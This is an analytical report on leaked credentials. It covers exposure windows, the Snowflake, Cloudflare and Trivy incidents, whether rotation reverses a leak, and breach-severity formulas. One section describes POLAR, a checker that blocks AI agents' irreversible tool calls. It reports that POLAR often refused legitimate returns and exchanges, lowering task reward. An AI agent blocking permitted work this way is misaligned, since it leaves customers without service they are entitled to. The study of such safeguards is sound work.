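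GitGuardian's reports also show that hiding a leak doesn't end the exposure window. It searched for private software registries that companies had accidentally left open to the internet. About 18% of the Docker registries it found became inaccessible to outsiders within weeks, but in several cases credentials from them still worked afterwards.

For many leaked credentials, nobody outside the owner's organisation can run such a test. A password for a company's internal database, or a token for software the company wrote itself, has no outside provider that could check it. GitGuardian found that 46% of critical secrets had no such check, so a team that fixes only confirmed keys would ignore them.

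That 46% comes from incidents that GitGuardian's business customers in its US system had not yet resolved. "Critical" means a score of at least 85 out of 100 on GitGuardian's own risk scale. The figure is therefore weak evidence about leaks in general, and a different scale could produce a different figure. Whatever the figure, if a scanner can't confirm that a credential works, the owner still doesn't know whether its exposure window has closed.

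Testing a leaked secret shows only whether it works at the time of the test. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public records of website certificates and found matches for 4.5% of the keys. By September 2025 only 2,600 of the matching certificates were still valid, but about half of the matched keys had belonged to a valid certificate when they leaked. A check that began in 2025 would have missed most of the period when a thief could have impersonated those websites.

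### The Snowflake thefts

Old passwords can still be used to steal data, as a 2024 attack on customers of Snowflake, the data storage service, showed. *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024) reports that a group known as UNC5537 stole data from about 165 organisations that used the service. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, traced every case it handled to stolen customer credentials, according to SecurityWeek.

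Most of these credentials came from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from infected computers. Some of the computers belonged to contractors, so Snowflake's customers would have had little chance of noticing the theft. Mandiant and Snowflake found that at least 79.7% of the accounts the attacker used had previously exposed credentials, according to Mandiant's account as quoted by TechTarget.

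The attacks began on 14 April 2024. Dark Reading's *Snowflake Cloud Accounts Felled by Rampant Credential Issues* adds that many of the credentials had not changed for at least two years, and that one came from an infostealer campaign in November 2020. That password was exposed for more than three years, although its owner could have ended the exposure at any time by changing it. The accounts also lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides the password, such as a code from a phone.

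In this case the malware took the passwords directly, so they were first copied when they leaked, and the model doesn't need to account for whether anyone made a copy. The harm depended on how long the passwords kept working. We can't tell from these thefts how often old passwords still work, because there is no count of the stolen passwords that failed.

### When the logs show no use

After revoking a key, a company will often search the provider's logs and find that no stranger used it. Someone may still have copied the key and be waiting to use it. In a 2026 case, a stolen credential was on underground markets for about seven weeks before attackers used it, according to Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* (2026). The SANS Internet Storm Center suspected that a crawler had collected some of its decoys days before anyone tried them. Kaduri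 and Braun saw access to a decoy server within four minutes, but nobody ever tried the key they had left on it.

The logs may also be incomplete. If a key was public for three years and the provider keeps logs for 90 days, most of that period is missing from the logs. Decrypting stolen files with a copied key leaves no trace in any provider's logs.

An absence of use is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how likely a copier would have been to use the key by now. Let *c* be the chance that someone copied the key and *u* the chance that anyone who did would have left a trace in the logs. If the logs show nothing, the chance that someone has a copy becomes

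*c*(1 − *u*) / (*c*(1 − *u*) + 1 − *c*)

With *c* set to the 60% from the 20-minute post, an empty log reduces the chance of a copy to 43% if half of all copiers would have used the key before the company checked. If only one in ten would have, the chance falls to 57%. These inputs are also illustrative, but even 43% is a substantial chance that a stranger has the key.

The stranger would have copied the whole log, including the 40 customers' identity numbers. The company's records would not show anyone using those numbers, so *u* is zero for them and the chance that someone copied them stays at 60%.

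## Whether rotating a credential partly reverses a leak

At minute 45, the company in the issue-tracker example revoked its storage key and issued a new one. Whether that should lower the leak's grade depends on which part of the harm the grade measures.

Suppose a stranger copied the key at minute 5 and had 40 minutes to use it. The harm then has four parts:

| Part of the harm | In the example | What rotating the storage key does |
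|---|---|---|
| Future use of the credential | The stranger could go on opening the storage | Ends it |
| Data already read | The stranger has downloaded the backup | Nothing |
| Changes and accounts left behind | The stranger has created a second key in the company's cloud account | Nothing, so staff have to find and delete the second key |
| Further secrets already taken | The backup contained the password to the customer database | Nothing, so staff have to change the password too |

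Rotating a credential only stops its future use, and for some encryption keys and keys fixed in hardware it doesn't do even that. Staff can delete an unknown account or change a stolen password if they know about it, but they can't make the stranger forget the data. Each further secret is also a leaked credential, and its harm divides into the same four parts.

If the stranger has not yet used the key, rotating it prevents all the harm it could have done. Much of the disagreement about rotation comes from people having different cases in mind.

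### Four credentials that Cloudflare missed

All four parts appear in an intrusion at Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas describe it in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. The intrusion began with a break-in at Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, where an attacker obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials on 18 October 2023. Cloudflare meant to rotate all of them, but out of thousands it missed one access token and three service accounts (accounts that programs use), because staff mistakenly believed they were unused.

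The attacker began trying these credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the theft. They read 202 pages in Cloudflare's internal wiki and 36 tickets in its bug tracker. Some of the tickets were about rotating secrets, and others about Cloudflare's response to the Okta break-in. Later the attacker viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to a server they could access. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether those copies left the company, so it treated them as stolen.

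The attacker also prepared for losing the stolen credentials. On 16 November they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so they could still get in if Cloudflare removed the service account they were using. Six days later they installed a program for controlling the server remotely.

An automatic alert reached Cloudflare's security team at 16:00 on 23 November, and the team disabled the stolen service account 35 minutes later. The team took another 48 minutes to find and disable the account the attacker had created. The remote-control program remained until the next day, and the attacker was last active at 10:44 that morning. An incident form that marked the leak as over when the team disabled the stolen account would have been about 18 hours too early.

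A few of the copied repositories contained encrypted secrets, which Cloudflare rotated immediately even though the encryption was strong. It then rotated every production credential, more than 5,000, and examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder.

Cloudflare could do less about what the attacker had read. It believed the attacker wanted to learn how its network was built and managed to break in more deeply later. Where it was in doubt, it changed whatever the attacker had been able to see, so that the information would be out of date. This can work for information about a network, but not for stolen customer records, because a company can't change the facts in them.

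The same theft is good evidence for prompt rotation. Prince and colleagues report no intrusion through any of the credentials that Cloudflare did rotate. If it had rotated the remaining four during the 27 days before the attacker tried them, the other three parts of the harm probably would not have occurred. This is the company's own account, although the security firm CrowdStrike investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

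### A rotation that took several days

Cloudflare left four credentials out of its rotation. In 2026, the maintainers of Trivy, a free program that checks software for security problems, may have exposed the new credentials to an attacker along with the old ones.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that in late February, attackers stole a powerful access token from the system that builds and releases the company's program Trivy. On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed the theft and rotated its credentials, but the rotation was incomplete, and the attackers still had some that worked. On 19 March they used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, an attack the team contained within about three hours. Three days later the attackers published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

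According to the maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the team took a few days to rotate its credentials and didn't revoke all the old ones at once. During that time, the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets as the team issued them. The advisory presents this only as a possibility.

If that is what happened, "rotated on 1 March" was true of some credentials, but a grader could infer almost nothing from it about whether the attacker still had access. The attacker keeps access until every stolen credential that can read the replacements stops working, and the owner has to replace any secret the attacker could have read before then, even if it has already been rotated.

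The malicious versions also collected passwords and keys from the computers that ran them. The advisory told users to treat every secret an affected system could access as exposed. An incomplete rotation at one organisation therefore led to new leaks at others, and only those other organisations could repair them.

### Three positions

People who agree about what rotation does can still disagree about what to call it.

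One position is that rotation reverses the leak if nobody used the credential. The stranger still has the old storage key, but it no longer works, and the company's new key does everything the old one did. GitHub's guidance on removing sensitive data gives this position some support, advising owners that revoking or rotating the secret "may be sufficient to solve your problem".

It is hard to show that nobody used the key, since an empty log doesn't prove it. GitHub's advice is also about whether rewriting a repository's history is worth the trouble. An owner can reasonably skip the rewrite without believing that the leak has been reversed.

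Another position is that rotation deserves partial credit because it compensates for a leak, even though it can't undo the leak. A company that revokes a leaked key after 45 minutes has usually prevented more harm than one that leaves it working for three years. Giving both leaks the same grade would misrepresent them and give companies no reason to revoke keys quickly.

Rotation prevented all the harm if the stranger hadn't yet used the key, but almost none if they had already taken everything they wanted. The company did the same thing in both cases, so no fixed amount of credit for rotation can be right for both.

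The remaining position is that the disclosure is irreversible and rotation only limits its consequences. The leak gave the secret to other people, and the owner can't take it back. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* warns that even deleting a whole repository doesn't fix the problem. GitGuardian advises owners to assume that a leaked secret is "compromised forever". This position is practical because a grader can apply it without knowing what any stranger did. It also treats the storage key and the customers' identity numbers consistently, since both were disclosed in the same post.

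But GitGuardian's next instruction is to revoke the secret and "remove the risk". The two pieces of advice are compatible only if "forever" refers to the string and "risk" to the access it gives. A label that records only the disclosure would be the same for a revoked key and a leaked diagnosis, so it would leave out much of what a person handling the leak needs to know.

### What counts as the earlier state

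Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, start from a definition used in planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal. An action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. In symbols, if action *a* turns state *s* into *a*(*s*), then *a* is reversible in *s* when there is a sequence π for which

π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*

In classical planning, a state is a list of facts that are true or false. Suppose a stranger copied the storage key but hadn't used it before the company rotated it:

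| Fact | Before the leak | After the leak | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can open its storage | True | True | True |
| A stranger can open the storage | False | True | False |
| A stranger has a copy of the old key | False | True | True |
| The storage service accepts the old key | True | True | False |

Rotation completely restores the state if the state consists only of who can open the storage, but not if it includes all four facts, because the last two have changed. The company wouldn't want to restore the last one, since that would make the leaked key work again.

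The planning definition therefore doesn't settle whether rotation reverses a leak, because the answer depends on which facts somebody chose to put in the list. Someone who cares only about access can reasonably say that rotating an unused key reverses the leak. That no longer holds if a stranger has downloaded the customer database, because any sensible list would include "a stranger has the customers' records", which stays true after rotation.

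### How POLAR scores an action

POLAR is a program that checks an AI agent's tool calls before they run and blocks those that nobody could adequately undo. It works as follows:

1. In advance, a human curator records for each tool whether its effects can be undone, and how.
2. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, the program works out the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls.
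3. It looks up a way to undo each proposed call, starting with the most recent, and combines these into a recovery sequence.
4. It gives each step of the sequence a score between 0 and 1.
5. It blocks the call if it can't find a complete sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80.

The curator's entries belong to five tiers:

| Tier | What the curator claims about the tool | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
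| Exact inverse | Another tool exactly undoes it | *w* | Two tools that switch one setting on and off |
| Bounded reversibility | It can undo its own effect while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the bags on a flight reservation |
| Compensable | Another action offsets it but leaves a named cost | *w* × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the difference in price |
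| Irreversible consumption | It uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| External side effect | It sends something outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate to a customer |

Here *w* is the curator's confidence in the entry, and the loss is the share of the effect that compensation can't make up for. If *w* is 0.9 and the loss is 0.05, the score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. In one set of 979 approved plans, those that relied on compensation scored either 0.855 or 0.810.

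The weakest step sets the score of the whole sequence:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), taken over every step *u* in π

A sequence whose steps score 1, 0.855 and 0 therefore scores 0, although their average is about 0.62. This rule is sensible for recovery, because undoing the first two steps doesn't make up for a third that nobody can undo.

### Where a curator would file the leaked key

A curator making an entry for posting a log that contains the storage key might file it as compensable, because the company can rotate the key. With a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.10, the post would score 0.81 and POLAR would allow it, but with a loss of 0.15 it would score 0.765 and POLAR would block it. If the curator instead filed the post as an external side effect, because it sends information outside the company, it would score 0.

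Curators can follow the rules for choosing a tier and still disagree about rotation. Kang and colleagues give curators a list of questions to ask in order, and the first one that fits decides the tier. The question about an inverse that leaves a named cost comes before the one about outbound messages. A curator who counts rotation as such an inverse would stop before reaching the external tier. A stricter curator could object that rotation changes which key works but doesn't take back the post, and would continue down the list.

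Filing the post in both tiers wouldn't make POLAR more cautious. Under the published procedure, an external side effect blocks a call only if the call doesn't also match a way of undoing it, so the entry for rotation would override the entry for the outbound message.

The size of the loss is just as hard to settle. Kang and colleagues suggest measuring it in a unit that suits the tools, such as a fee as a share of the price or a delay in days, but a stolen customer database has no such unit. The curator also fixes the loss before the agent starts, so a key that the company revokes within a minute scores the same as one it leaves active for three years.

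The weakest-step rule could help if the post counted as three separate disclosures. The identity numbers would score 0, so the whole post would too, however well the company could compensate for the key. But POLAR's entries describe tools, not the text an agent passes to them. Under a single entry for "create issue", a bug report with no secrets would get the same score as one containing a key.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, not on leaks. The average task reward, which measures how well an agent completes its tasks, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the shop, it fell for five of the six models. POLAR had often refused to return or exchange delivered goods because it treated these actions as external side effects, though customers can have good reasons to request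 them. Kang and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the lower reward, which is at least some evidence that the choice of tier matters in practice.

There is less evidence that the scoring itself helps. In further tests with one model on the airline tasks, a version of POLAR that recognised only exact inverses gained 0.087 in reward, while the full version gained 0.080. None of the airline's tools had an exact inverse, so the reduced version blocked nearly every change. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, the tests don't show that POLAR does better than a program that simply refuses, and task reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm.

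POLAR's appendix also contains an older prompt for a comparison method, which the main results don't use. It has a language model judge whether a tool call has an irreversible impact, defined as one that "cannot be undone or compensated". By that definition, posting a rotatable key is reversible, because rotation compensates for it. POLAR's own tiers, however, separate compensable actions from reversible ones. Anyone who used such a prompt to label a collection of leaks would let its wording settle whether rotation reverses a leak, perhaps without noticing.

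### Harm averted and state restored

Giving partial credit for rotating a leaked credential can mean either that rotation prevented some harm or that it restored part of the state before the leak. The issue-tracker example shows how different these can be.

Suppose the customer database holds 30,000 records and will gain another 12,000 over the next year. It accepts connections from the internet, and a stranger with working access would keep reading it all year. In every case below, the company deletes the post at minute 20 and rotates the storage key at minute 45.

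| What happened | Records exposed without any response at minute 45 | Records exposed in fact | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody copied the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A stranger copied the key but hadn't used it | 42,000 | 0 | 42,000 |
| A stranger found the database password in the backup and copied the database, and the company also changed that password at minute 45 | 42,000 | 30,000 | 12,000 |
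| The same, but the company never changed the database password | 42,000 | 42,000 | 0 |

In the cases where a stranger had a copy, the response averted all, 29% or none of the harm. A fixed score of 0.81 for "leaked, then rotated" would not fit any of these cases. No exposed record became secret again in any row.

Harm averted is an estimate because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If nobody copied the key, rotating it averted nothing, but the company was still right to rotate it because it couldn't have known. Staff can partly check whether the earlier state has returned. They can test whether the old key still works and look for unrecognised accounts, but they can't search a stranger's computer.

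An incident report should therefore have separate entries for the disclosure and the rotation. In the third case, it would record that future access to the storage ended at minute 45, that changing the passwords probably protected 12,000 future customers, and that a stranger still has 30,000 records. The disclosure would remain listed as irreversible. Separate entries give the staff who rotated the credentials full credit for what they prevented without making the agent's post look more reversible than it was.

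If nobody used the key, the same report would show an irreversible disclosure with no residual harm from the key. The disclosure is irreversible because someone may still have the old string, but that string no longer matters.

### Telling people and keeping a record

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes a similar distinction. Under Article 34, an organisation must tell people about a breach of their personal data if it is likely to put them at high risk. Article 34(3)(b) removes this duty if the organisation has since taken measures that ensure the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. Article 33(5) still requires it to document every personal data breach, including the facts, the effects and what it did to remedy them.

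Later action can thus change whom the organisation has to warn, but the breach stays on record, along with the repair. Under Article 34(3)(b), the action must also ensure that the high risk has gone, so making harm somewhat less likely isn't enough.

Decisions not to report a breach can also turn out to be wrong. The EDPB gives the example of a lost device whose contents are securely encrypted. If the key is safe and the organisation has another copy of the data, it doesn't have to notify the regulator. But if the organisation later learns that someone had obtained the key, it has to reassess the risk and may have to report the loss. The same caution makes sense after rotating a credential. Cloudflare's security team found the attacker's own account 48 minutes after disabling the stolen one, so any assessment made in between would have needed revision.

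If the GDPR applied to the company in the issue-tracker example, rotating the storage key wouldn't change its obligations to the 40 customers whose identity numbers were in the post. If complete logs showed that nobody had opened the storage before the key stopped working, the company would have a strong case that the 30,000 customers in the database were no longer at high risk. If the logs covered only part of the 45 minutes, it would be harder to claim that rotation had removed that risk. If a stranger had already copied the database, rotation came too late to protect those customers. The company would have to document the breach in all three cases, because the 40 identity numbers were public for 20 minutes.

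## Severity formulas for breaches and vulnerabilities

The company in the issue-tracker example must judge how badly the leak could affect the 40 customers in the posted log to decide whether it has to warn them. Article 34 of the GDPR uses the term "high risk" but sets no scale for it. Regulators, standards bodies and security companies have published formulas and tier schemes for such judgements. Nearly all cover what a leak exposes, but few cover how long the exposure lasted, and hardly any cover whether somebody can make the leaked secret useless.

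### ENISA's formula

Experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities worked with the EU's cybersecurity agency on ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity of personal data* (2013). It defines severity as the estimated size of the potential impact on the people whose data leaked, and calculates it as

SE = DPC × EI + CB

DPC, the data processing context, is a score from 1 to 4 for how sensitive the data is. It starts from one of four categories:

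| Category | Basic score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | Names, contact details, education |
| Behavioural | 2 | Location, phone records, shopping habits |
| Financial | 3 | Income, bank statements, invoices |
| Sensitive | 4 | Health, political affiliation, sexual life |

The grader then adjusts the score for context, which can move any type of data to any point on the scale. A list of names and telephone numbers scores 1 if it comes from a supermarket, 2 from a seller of luxury cars, and 3 from an online pharmacy for people with diabetes. If the people on the list work undercover for the police, it scores 4. When a breach involves several categories of data, the grader uses the highest score.

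EI, the ease of identification, is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on how easily someone could match the data to a particular person. A common name alone scores 0.25 when matched against a whole country's population, a clear photograph alone scores 0.75, and an identity number with a full name scores 1.

CB, the circumstances of the breach, adds points for what happened to the data:

- The audience adds 0 if the data was at risk but there is no evidence of misuse, as with a laptop lost in transit. It adds 0.25 if the data went to known recipients, and 0.5 if an unknown number of people could get it, as on a public message board.
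- Altered data adds up to 0.5, and so does data that its owner can no longer reach.
- Malicious intent adds 0.5.

The total falls into one of four bands:

| Score | Severity | What the people affected may face |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Low | At most a few inconveniences, such as re-entering information |
| 2 to below 3 | Medium | Significant inconveniences, such as extra costs or stress |
| 3 to below 4 | High | Significant consequences, such as losing money or a job |
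| 4 or more | Very high | Significant or even irreversible consequences, such as lasting illness or death |

If a leak only affects confidentiality, its circumstances can add at most one point to the score, which can raise the severity by at most one band. ENISA also flags breaches that affect more than 100 people and data that outsiders can't read, for example because of strong encryption, but neither flag changes the score.

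### Grading a login by what it opens

ENISA grades a login by what it gives access to, because it doesn't treat credentials as a category of data. A username and password score 1 for an online music shop, 2 for a supermarket site that shows past shopping lists, and 3 for a national tax account that shows income. A login for online banking scores 4 if it also allows transfers.

Suppose a bank employee accidentally posts customers' names and online banking logins on a public message board. The data context is 4, the names make identification certain, and the audience is unknown:

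4 × 1 + 0.5 = 4.5

This is a very high severity. If a thief had stolen the logins and posted them, malicious intent would raise the score to 5.

This rule brings part of the blast radius into the formula. It covers the systems a credential "gives access to" but doesn't specify whether these include systems that a thief reaches through further secrets. The number of people affected never changes the score, though a large number triggers the flag.

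In the issue-tracker example, a grader could treat the 40 customers' names and identity numbers as simple data, because ENISA lists identity numbers among the things that identify a person rather than among its four categories of data. The score would then be 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, a low severity. If the customer database contains nothing more sensitive, the storage key that leads to 30,000 such records also scores 1.5, with a flag for the number of people. The grader may raise the data score and explain why, but ENISA's listed factors don't include how hard the numbers are to replace.

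### Whether a password reset could lower the score

ENISA's formula has no term for revocation. The closest is a rule that lowers the data score when the organisation is certain that the data is invalid or inaccurate. In one example, a bank leaks card details that are more than ten years old. The data scores 1 because the cards no longer work, whereas full details of working cards score 4.

If the bank in the previous example resets every leaked password within an hour, the posted logins are as useless on its site as those old card numbers. Counting the reset as invalidity would lower the data score from 4 to 1, the total from 4.5 to 1.5, and the severity from very high to low.

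This would extend ENISA's method. Its examples of invalid data, old cards and undeliverable postal addresses, were out of date before any leak. ENISA also expects the organisation to use the information it has at the time of the breach.

The extension is reasonable only if nobody used the passwords during that hour. If a thief logged in and copied a year of bank statements, those statements are still accurate after the reset, and they score 4 before any points for circumstances. Only the highest data score counts, so the bank would use the statements' score instead of the invalid passwords' score, provided it knew about the copying and included the statements. A reset also doesn't invalidate the same password on other sites. The bank could report 4.5 for the original leak and 1.5 for what remained after the reset, along with the evidence that nobody had logged in.

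ENISA scores a breach lower for recovery only when a backup can repair the damage. Altered data that someone may have misused adds 0.25 if the owner can recover the original and 0.5 if not, with a similar difference for data that has become unavailable. For a loss of confidentiality, the points depend only on the audience, so a post that was public for 20 minutes adds 0.5, the same as one that was public for three years.

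In the top band, "irreversible" refers to the consequences for a person, so a permanent leak of trivial facts would still have a low severity.

None of ENISA's examples of data scores involves biometrics, so a grader might classify the customer's face template as simple data, as a kind of personal detail, or as sensitive data. If the template is linked to the customer's name, the total is 1.5 as simple data and 4.5 as sensitive data. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, which supports the higher score. But even that score would be the same whether or not the company can replace the template.

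ENISA published the method as a working document and planned to develop it into a practical tool. National authorities supplied test cases to evaluate it, but the document doesn't include the results. The method's scores are best read as the judgment of the experts who set them.

### A British version that adds

The UK's data protection regulator adapted the formula for breaches of the personal data it holds itself. ICO's *PDB Assessment Methodology* (2023) keeps the three terms but adds them all together:

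SE = DPC + EI + CB

Each term is 0, 1 or 2:

| Term | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data context | Simple data | Behavioural or financial data | Sensitive data |
| Ease of identification | Strongly encrypted, or impossible to match to a person | Readable, but hard to match without more information | Readable and easy to match |
| Circumstances of a disclosure | Known recipients, no evidence of illegal use | Unknown recipients, no evidence of illegal use | Malicious |

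A total of 0 to 2 is low, 3 to 4 is medium, and 5 to 6 is high. Staff can handle a low-scoring breach locally but must report a high-scoring one to the regulator and the people affected. The ICO calls the result both a severity and a priority, two things that GitLab tries to keep separate.

Adding the terms can change which of two leaks looks worse. Suppose a bank accidentally emails named customers' account balances for the past month to a few known recipients, and a thief steals test results from a laboratory and publishes them. The results have codes instead of patients' names, and the list linking codes to patients is still safe.

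| Calculation | Bank balances | Laboratory results | Worse leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA's method | 3 × 1 + 0.25 = 3.25 | 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2 | Bank |
| ENISA's numbers, all added | 3 + 1 + 0.25 = 4.25 | 4 + 0.25 + 1 = 5.25 | Laboratory |
| ICO's method | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | Laboratory |
| ICO's numbers in ENISA's formula | 1 × 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 × 1 + 2 = 4 | Laboratory |

With ENISA's numbers, replacing the multiplication with addition reverses the order and ranks the laboratory leak above the bank leak. Because so few people could connect a result to a patient, the formula multiplies the laboratory data's score by 0.25, which removes three quarters of its weight. Addition lowers the laboratory leak's score by only 0.75 points relative to the bank leak, and its more sensitive data and malicious circumstances outweigh that.

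The last row shows that the scales also affect the ranking. The ICO gives malice a third of the maximum score, and on its scales the laboratory leak scores as more severe whether the grader multiplies or adds.

Multiplying factors makes sense when one determines whether another matters at all. Test results that nobody can link to a patient do patients little harm, however sensitive they are. But with multiplication, one mistaken estimate can make a serious leak look minor. If the thief later obtains the list of codes, the laboratory leak rises from 2 to 5 under ENISA's method, but only from 5 to 6 under the ICO's. A sum changes less when an estimate proves wrong, but it can also rank a leak highly for features that do no harm on their own. Anyone who assigns weights to disclosures in a benchmark for AI agents also has to choose between multiplying and adding.

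The ICO's version has no term for revocation or duration. Like ENISA's, it distinguishes recoverable from unrecoverable cases only when data was altered or became unavailable.

### CVSS and downstream systems

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) specifies how to score software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams sometimes use it to score leaked keys, even though a leaked key isn't a software flaw. The standard does fit credentials that a manufacturer builds into a product, since anyone who finds them can use them without already having an account.

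The person scoring a flaw picks values for a series of metrics. Some describe how hard an attack is, and others describe its impact on confidentiality, integrity (whether data is still correct) and availability. CVSS 4.0 rates each impact as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for "subsequent systems", meaning everything outside it that the attack affects.

For the storage key, the vulnerable system would be the cloud storage. The customer database and the email service would be subsequent systems, because a thief can reach them only with secrets from the backup. CVSS therefore has metrics that cover downstream access, which ENISA's method lacks. A grader who looked only at the storage would leave the impacts on subsequent systems at "none", while one who followed the secrets would probably set their confidentiality impact to "high".

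But three levels can't distinguish one downstream database from twenty. FIRST lists the number of affected customers as a factor outside the score. It also tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker could achieve, so two careful analysts may stop at different points along a chain of secrets.

Where the scorer draws the boundary between systems can change which set an impact belongs to. If a database serves only one smart speaker, FIRST counts the two as a single system. By the same reasoning, a password that opens a speaker and its dedicated database would have no downstream effect, but one that leads from the speaker to a shared customer database would.

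CVSS accounts for likelihood with a metric for whether attackers already exploit the flaw or have tools to do so. The score is lower if nobody has reported an attack and no attack code is public. CVSS has no metric for how long a secret was exposed.

To set scores for CVSS v4.0, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 groups and had experts compare the groups to rank them. CERT/CC notes that, in practice, a program finds the score in a lookup table. This avoids the artificial choice between adding and multiplying the values, but users have to trust the experts' ranking.

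There is some evidence that CVSS scores accurately reflect the judgements of the people who maintain the standard. A draft of NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared those judgements with the formula from an earlier version of CVSS and found that the scores differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. No check this close has been reported for the other methods here, but it doesn't establish that flaws with higher scores cause more harm.

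A severity formula can't rank leaked secrets if they are all given the same values. In a list of findings from the security company Invicti, an SSH key, which programmers use to log in to other computers, has the same CVSS 3.0 values as keys for SendGrid, Sentry and Slack. All are rated "medium", with a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. Yet an SSH key for an administrator's account would let a thief change almost anything on the server. The values may suit an average finding, but they don't account for what a particular key gives access to.

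### Two metrics that don't affect the score

CVSS 4.0 also has optional "supplemental" metrics, which never change the score. Rapid7 (2023) summarises two that seem relevant to leaks:

- Recovery is a system's ability to resume performance and availability after an attack. It can be automatic, need a user's action, or be impossible.
- Value Density is the level of resources an attacker gains from a single attack, which can be diffuse or concentrated.

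"Recovery" concerns the return of service, though its name suggests a measure of reversibility. If a stranger copies the company's customer database without disturbing it, there is no service to restore, but the stranger still has 30,000 people's records. If an attacker wipes a test server that has no backup, recovery may be impossible even though no secret has leaked. Grading leaks by this metric would often rank them backwards.

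Value Density is closer to a measure of blast radius. A target is either concentrated, like a database with every customer's records, or diffuse, like one customer's phone. The metric has only these two values, so it can't show how far access extends.

Another supplemental metric, Vulnerability Response Effort, rates the work of fixing a flaw as low, moderate or high. It could record how hard a credential is to replace, which helps in planning the repair but doesn't measure harm.

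### Schemes made for credentials

RedHunt Labs' *Understanding Credential Severity* is a guide that sorts leaked credentials into four tiers by considering four factors together:

- the access a credential gives, from full control to a single restricted function
- how much of the organisation it affects
- how sensitive the data is
- whether the credential is active, recently rotated, expired or of unknown status.

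A production database administrator's password is critical and needs immediate rotation. High-tier credentials should be rotated within 24 hours, medium-tier ones within a week, and low-tier ones during normal maintenance.

Unlike in the formulas above, revocation affects the grade here. An expired credential from a system that no longer exists belongs in the low tier, while one that was recently rotated may still work somewhere. But this factor describes only the credential's present state, so the storage key could drop to a lower tier after minute 45 even if a stranger had already copied the customer database. The tier is useful for deciding which key to rotate next but misleading as a record of harm.

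RedHunt Labs' guide has no formula, so two people could give different grades to an administrator's key for a system full of invented test data. The guide also puts public Google Maps keys in the low tier, which was safe until some of those keys gained access to Gemini. RedHunt Labs advises treating doubtful cases as more severe, but reports no test of whether its tiers match real damage or whether different graders agree.

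A proposal with numbers comes from Rudneva, in *Misclassification of Exposed Credentials in Bug Bounties*. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who report security problems. Rudneva describes two that rejected reports of leaked administrator credentials as out of scope, although the companies revoked the credentials. The proposed index would give such reports a grade by adding six scores from 1 to 5:

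| Factor | Slack token, public for 3 years | Asana key, public for 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | 5 | 5 |
| Duration of exposure | 5 | 5 |
| Blast radius | 5 | 5 |
| Ease of discovery | 5 | 5 |
| Sensitivity of the data | 4 | 4 |
| Potential to reach other systems | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 26 | 27 |

Rudneva gives the Asana key a total of 24, although its scores add up to 27. Its duration score also conflicts with the index's scale, which reserves 5 for three years or more. Unlike the other schemes, the index counts duration, but its lowest score covers everything under a month, so a key that was public for 20 minutes scores the same as one that was public for three weeks. Attackers have found decoy keys on GitHub within minutes, so most of the increase in risk may happen before the score rises.

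Several factors also overlap. Privileges, sensitive data and the potential to reach other systems all help determine the blast radius, so a powerful key gains points for the same danger more than once. Rudneva justifies the Slack token's blast radius partly by how many people could see it, which the score for ease of discovery already covers.

Adding the scores can also rank a worthless key above one that exposes sensitive data. A key that opens nothing of value but has been in a public repository for three years would score 1 + 5 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 14. A key that can read one database of medical records, has a blast radius of 2, and leaked last week in a private repository might score 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 11. The worthless key earns points for its long exposure even though there is nothing to steal. Multiplying value by ease of attack, as RiskHarvester does, gives exposure less weight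 when the data is worth little.

The index also omits revocability. Both example credentials kept their "critical" scores even though they had been revoked. That is defensible if the score measures how dangerous the exposure had been, but it means the index can't distinguish a replaceable key from something nobody can replace. Rudneva calls the index "validated" but doesn't describe a test. The two examples show how the index works, but they don't establish that its scores are right.

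Bug bounty companies have considered revocability. Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* (2021) gave its top priority, P1, to any disclosed secret for a publicly accessible system. In a 2018 discussion of that taxonomy, which Lightrun reposted, one participant argued that leaked source code could do a company more harm than a leaked API key, because the company can rotate the key but can't undo the code leak. They wanted a separate entry for leaked code, with a priority that varied case by case if necessary. Another participant replied that the existing entries for sensitive data were enough.

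### A form without a formula

European regulators have proposed collecting many of these factors without combining them. EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026) is a common form for reporting breaches under the GDPR. The Board adopted it in June for public consultation until 5 August and planned to then set a date for introducing it (EDPB, 2026).

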